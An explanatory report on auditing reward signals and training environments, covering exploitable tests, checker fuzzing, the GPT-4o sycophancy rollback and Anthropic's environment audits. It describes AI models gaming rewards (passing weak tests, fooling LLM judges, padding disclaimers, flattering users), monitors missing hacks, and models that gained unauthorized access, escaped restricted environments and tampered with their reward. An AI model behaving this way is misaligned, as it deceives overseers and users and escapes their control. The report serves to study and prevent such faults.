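The 6.9% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, not the tests' false-positive rate, which can't be calculated because the training set left out the rejected patches. But 6.9% is more useful to anyone about to train on the data. The same kind of audit gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third, released by NVIDIA. Two of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's set came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch that didn't address the bug report could still earn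 the full reward.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark released in 2026, Rajan measured both attacks and ordinary submissions. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%), while model judges confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%). The first figure is a percentage of tasks and the second a percentage of patches, but they suggest that leading models rarely used the loopholes. The measured error rate also depends on the standard of proof. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, though it examined different models and attempts and used a different rule for confirming an error.

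Rajan did not test whether rewarding wrong patches makes the trained model worse, but Zhang did, using small models and short Python problems. Zhang trained some policies against the original tests, about three per problem, and others against a larger set, about 105 per problem. After 400 steps, the policies trained on the larger set were only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. The weaker tests inflated the policies' apparent success by 8.37 points during training, but this had little effect on what they learned.

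One explanation is that training added few new errors. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, which continued to pass the weak tests. Zhang limits the result to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and this length of training. The larger test set also scored the new problems, and its own faults could have hidden a small difference.

### Repairing the tests

Having a language model write a new test for each exploit is the obvious repair and an easy one, but it can produce tests that would penalize correct work if they were part of a reward. Rajan had a model write 111 tests. Six never ran properly, and 65 of the other 105 (61.9%) failed on the known fix. One used a wrong import path, and another required the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

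An LLM judge did not reliably identify the good tests. When the repair process did not check new tests against the known fix, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the new tests on both the known fix and the exploits, only one task had tests that accepted the fix and rejected the exploits. Discarding every test that rejected the known fix helped, but 16 of the judge's 42 checkable approvals were still wrong because those tests also accepted the exploit.

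The audit's own software also had faults. Some of the repair runs loaded exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of their 20 targets were the wrong text. The software gave no error message, and Rajan found the problem only by running the tests.

Later repairs kept a test only if the known fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced a usable test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan found in the SWE-agent-LM data. Such tests can also reject patches other than the ones they were written for. On the eight DeepSWE tasks with confirmed wrong patches, the new tests rejected 31 of 437 previously passing patches, including 19 that nobody had reviewed. Some of those 19 could be correct.

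A large repair effort can still leave many flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to hack 100 tasks from the new version and succeeded on 23. Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

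### Fuzzing automatic checkers

Auditors can find some flaws without an attacker model. *Fuzzing* is a method of testing software on many automatically generated, deliberately odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to automatic checkers of mathematical answers, code and *tool calls*, which are structured requests from a model to another program. The fuzzer changes answers in set ways, such as adding a contradictory result, and gives each changed answer to a loose checker and a strict one. If only the loose checker accepts an answer, the auditor inspects that case for a bug.

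Ray built the loose checkers with known bugs, then fixed the bugs one at a time. The table shows the results for 500 faulty tool calls.

| Checks in place | Faulty calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Also checks the tool's name | 74.8% |
| Also checks the values | 37.4% |
| Also rejects extra fields | 24.8% |
| Also rejects duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Also rejects any surrounding text | 0% |

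Checking the values had the largest effect, but this partly reflects the choice of test cases. Ray lists eight kinds of faulty call, and each drop in the table is close to a multiple of one eighth, so the rates seem to reflect how many of those kinds each check blocks. An auditor would still have to measure how often the policy makes each kind of faulty call to calculate its exposure.

The test on existing software is more informative, though small. Math-verify, a popular checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labeled wrong. All ten mentioned the right number in passing but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers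 written in other ways.

A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it failed to read any of them, so its perfect score does not show whether it can tell good calls from bad ones. Ray therefore recommends reporting a checker's false-positive rate together with the number of inputs it could read.

Ray also ran a simple search that kept and varied whichever answer templates earned the most reward. Against the buggy mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97 out of 1, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. In 94 of 100 trials, two queries were enough to find an exploit. The search trained no language model and chose from a fixed collection of templates that already contained exploits, so these figures don't show how quickly a real policy would find the bugs.

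A fuzzer can also damage a correct output, much as auditors plant errors. Rajan tried this on the programs that grade 40 scientific tasks, using 780 altered outputs, and five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only a table's length and smallest value, so it gave full marks even when the locations it was supposed to grade had been replaced by "not a number". Rajan's attacks had broken none of the five, probably because an attacker looks for an easy way to pass, whereas a fuzzer also tries changes that no attacker would think useful.

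### Asking the model to report exploits

A policy can help audit its own training environment (the tasks, the tools it can use and the program that assigns the reward). Before the real training run, the developer does a trial run with a prompt that asks the policy to look for unintended ways to earn reward, use them, and write a fixed label and an explanation each time. Reinforcement learning makes successful exploits more common, but the labels make them easy to find. The developer checks which exploits are real, fixes the environment and repeats the trial until no new ones appear. The real run then starts from the original policy with an ordinary prompt.

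Unlike a fixed list of flaws, the trial has the advantage of giving the auditor outputs that were optimized against the reviewer. The method has worked in one environment, but there is little other evidence for it so far. It should work best for exploits that require deliberate steps, such as editing a test file. A policy could learn to flatter users without ever reasoning about it, and its report would then omit the flattery. The report may also omit habits the policy had before the trial.

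Reported exploits are also harder to confirm and fix in chat environments. If a policy reports that it invented a citation because users might approve, the developer learns of a real weakness but can't stop users from approving of invented citations.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

The best-documented failure of a reviewer in a widely used product involved users' approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

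OpenAI trained the model on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favored agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

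This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so the accounts can't show how much of the change that signal caused.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
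| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Experts who spent time talking to the model | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions should outweigh the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have been an independent check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users approve of flattery, a policy that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the trial. Only the expert reviewers applied a different standard, and they did notice something.

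An auditor could have looked for this fault in advance with counterfactual pairs, which researchers have already used to measure sycophancy in reward models. But testing each signal separately might not have been enough, because the fault appears to have come from combining them. The auditor would have needed to test the complete reward with the weights planned for training.

OpenAI monitored the new model for two days after the release. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even when the only evidence was an expert's judgment and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and might let volunteers try some models early. In training,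 it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### A reward traced after release

A later case shows how long a reviewer's preference can go unnoticed when the result is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company noticed the rise that month but did not consider it alarming, and it found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious.

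Responses from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then used an AI coding agent to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. The answers may have differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair would give, but the comparison helped OpenAI identify one reward among many as a likely source.

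The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the rewarded style transferred to other prompts, and that developers may have reinforced it by reusing the model's answers as training examples. An audit that measured exposure only under the Nerdy prompt would have underestimated the effect.

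The comparison that exposed the reward required only a set of scored answers, so OpenAI could have run it before training if someone had thought to look for creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but also had to add an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt to suppress the habit.

Post-mortems like these can show that a reward had a fault and which checks missed it, but not how often audits succeed. A company has good reason to explain a failure that its users have noticed, but an audit that removes a flaw before training leaves nothing for users to notice. Post-mortems also leave out flaws that nobody has recognized. Records of pre-training audits give a better idea of how often audits work, because they can include flaws that developers caught in time.

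### Environments audited before training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked the training environments for its model Claude Mythos Preview in advance. It looked for reward hacks, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and for rewards that did not match the instructions. The checks found numerous problems, which the company fixed, but missed others. Anthropic says it has not quantified how effective the process is.

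It did test the monitoring that looks for reward hacks during training, using realistic examples of known hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. It did not reliably detect some others, including doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that an LLM judge accepted it. Both can look like ordinary work, so the 90% figure may not apply to the reviewer errors that are hardest to see.

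The company also found that, in about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had let the program that assigned the reward see the model's private reasoning. This could have taught the model to hide its reasoning, even if the program judged the final answers correctly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the audits did not prevent reward hacking in the main training run. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits.

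By that spring, developers were creating environments faster than Anthropic could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacks to tasks that did not work. That figure combines several kinds of fault and counts only those that one audit found, so it does not show how many flawed environments remained. Anthropic could estimate that number by planting known flaws in some environments.

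Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. An audit of the full process therefore has to measure how people respond to warnings as well as how many flaws the monitors detect.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, which gave it a further reason to examine its training environments. It suspects that flawed environments contributed, though it also blames the way the tests were set up. To investigate, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the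 model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

Anthropic suspects that its audits prevented more serious problems. The experiment supports this indirectly by showing how much harm flawed environments can do when a developer concentrates them in training. It didn't compare ordinary training with and without the audits, so it doesn't measure how much harm they prevented. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove flawed environments.
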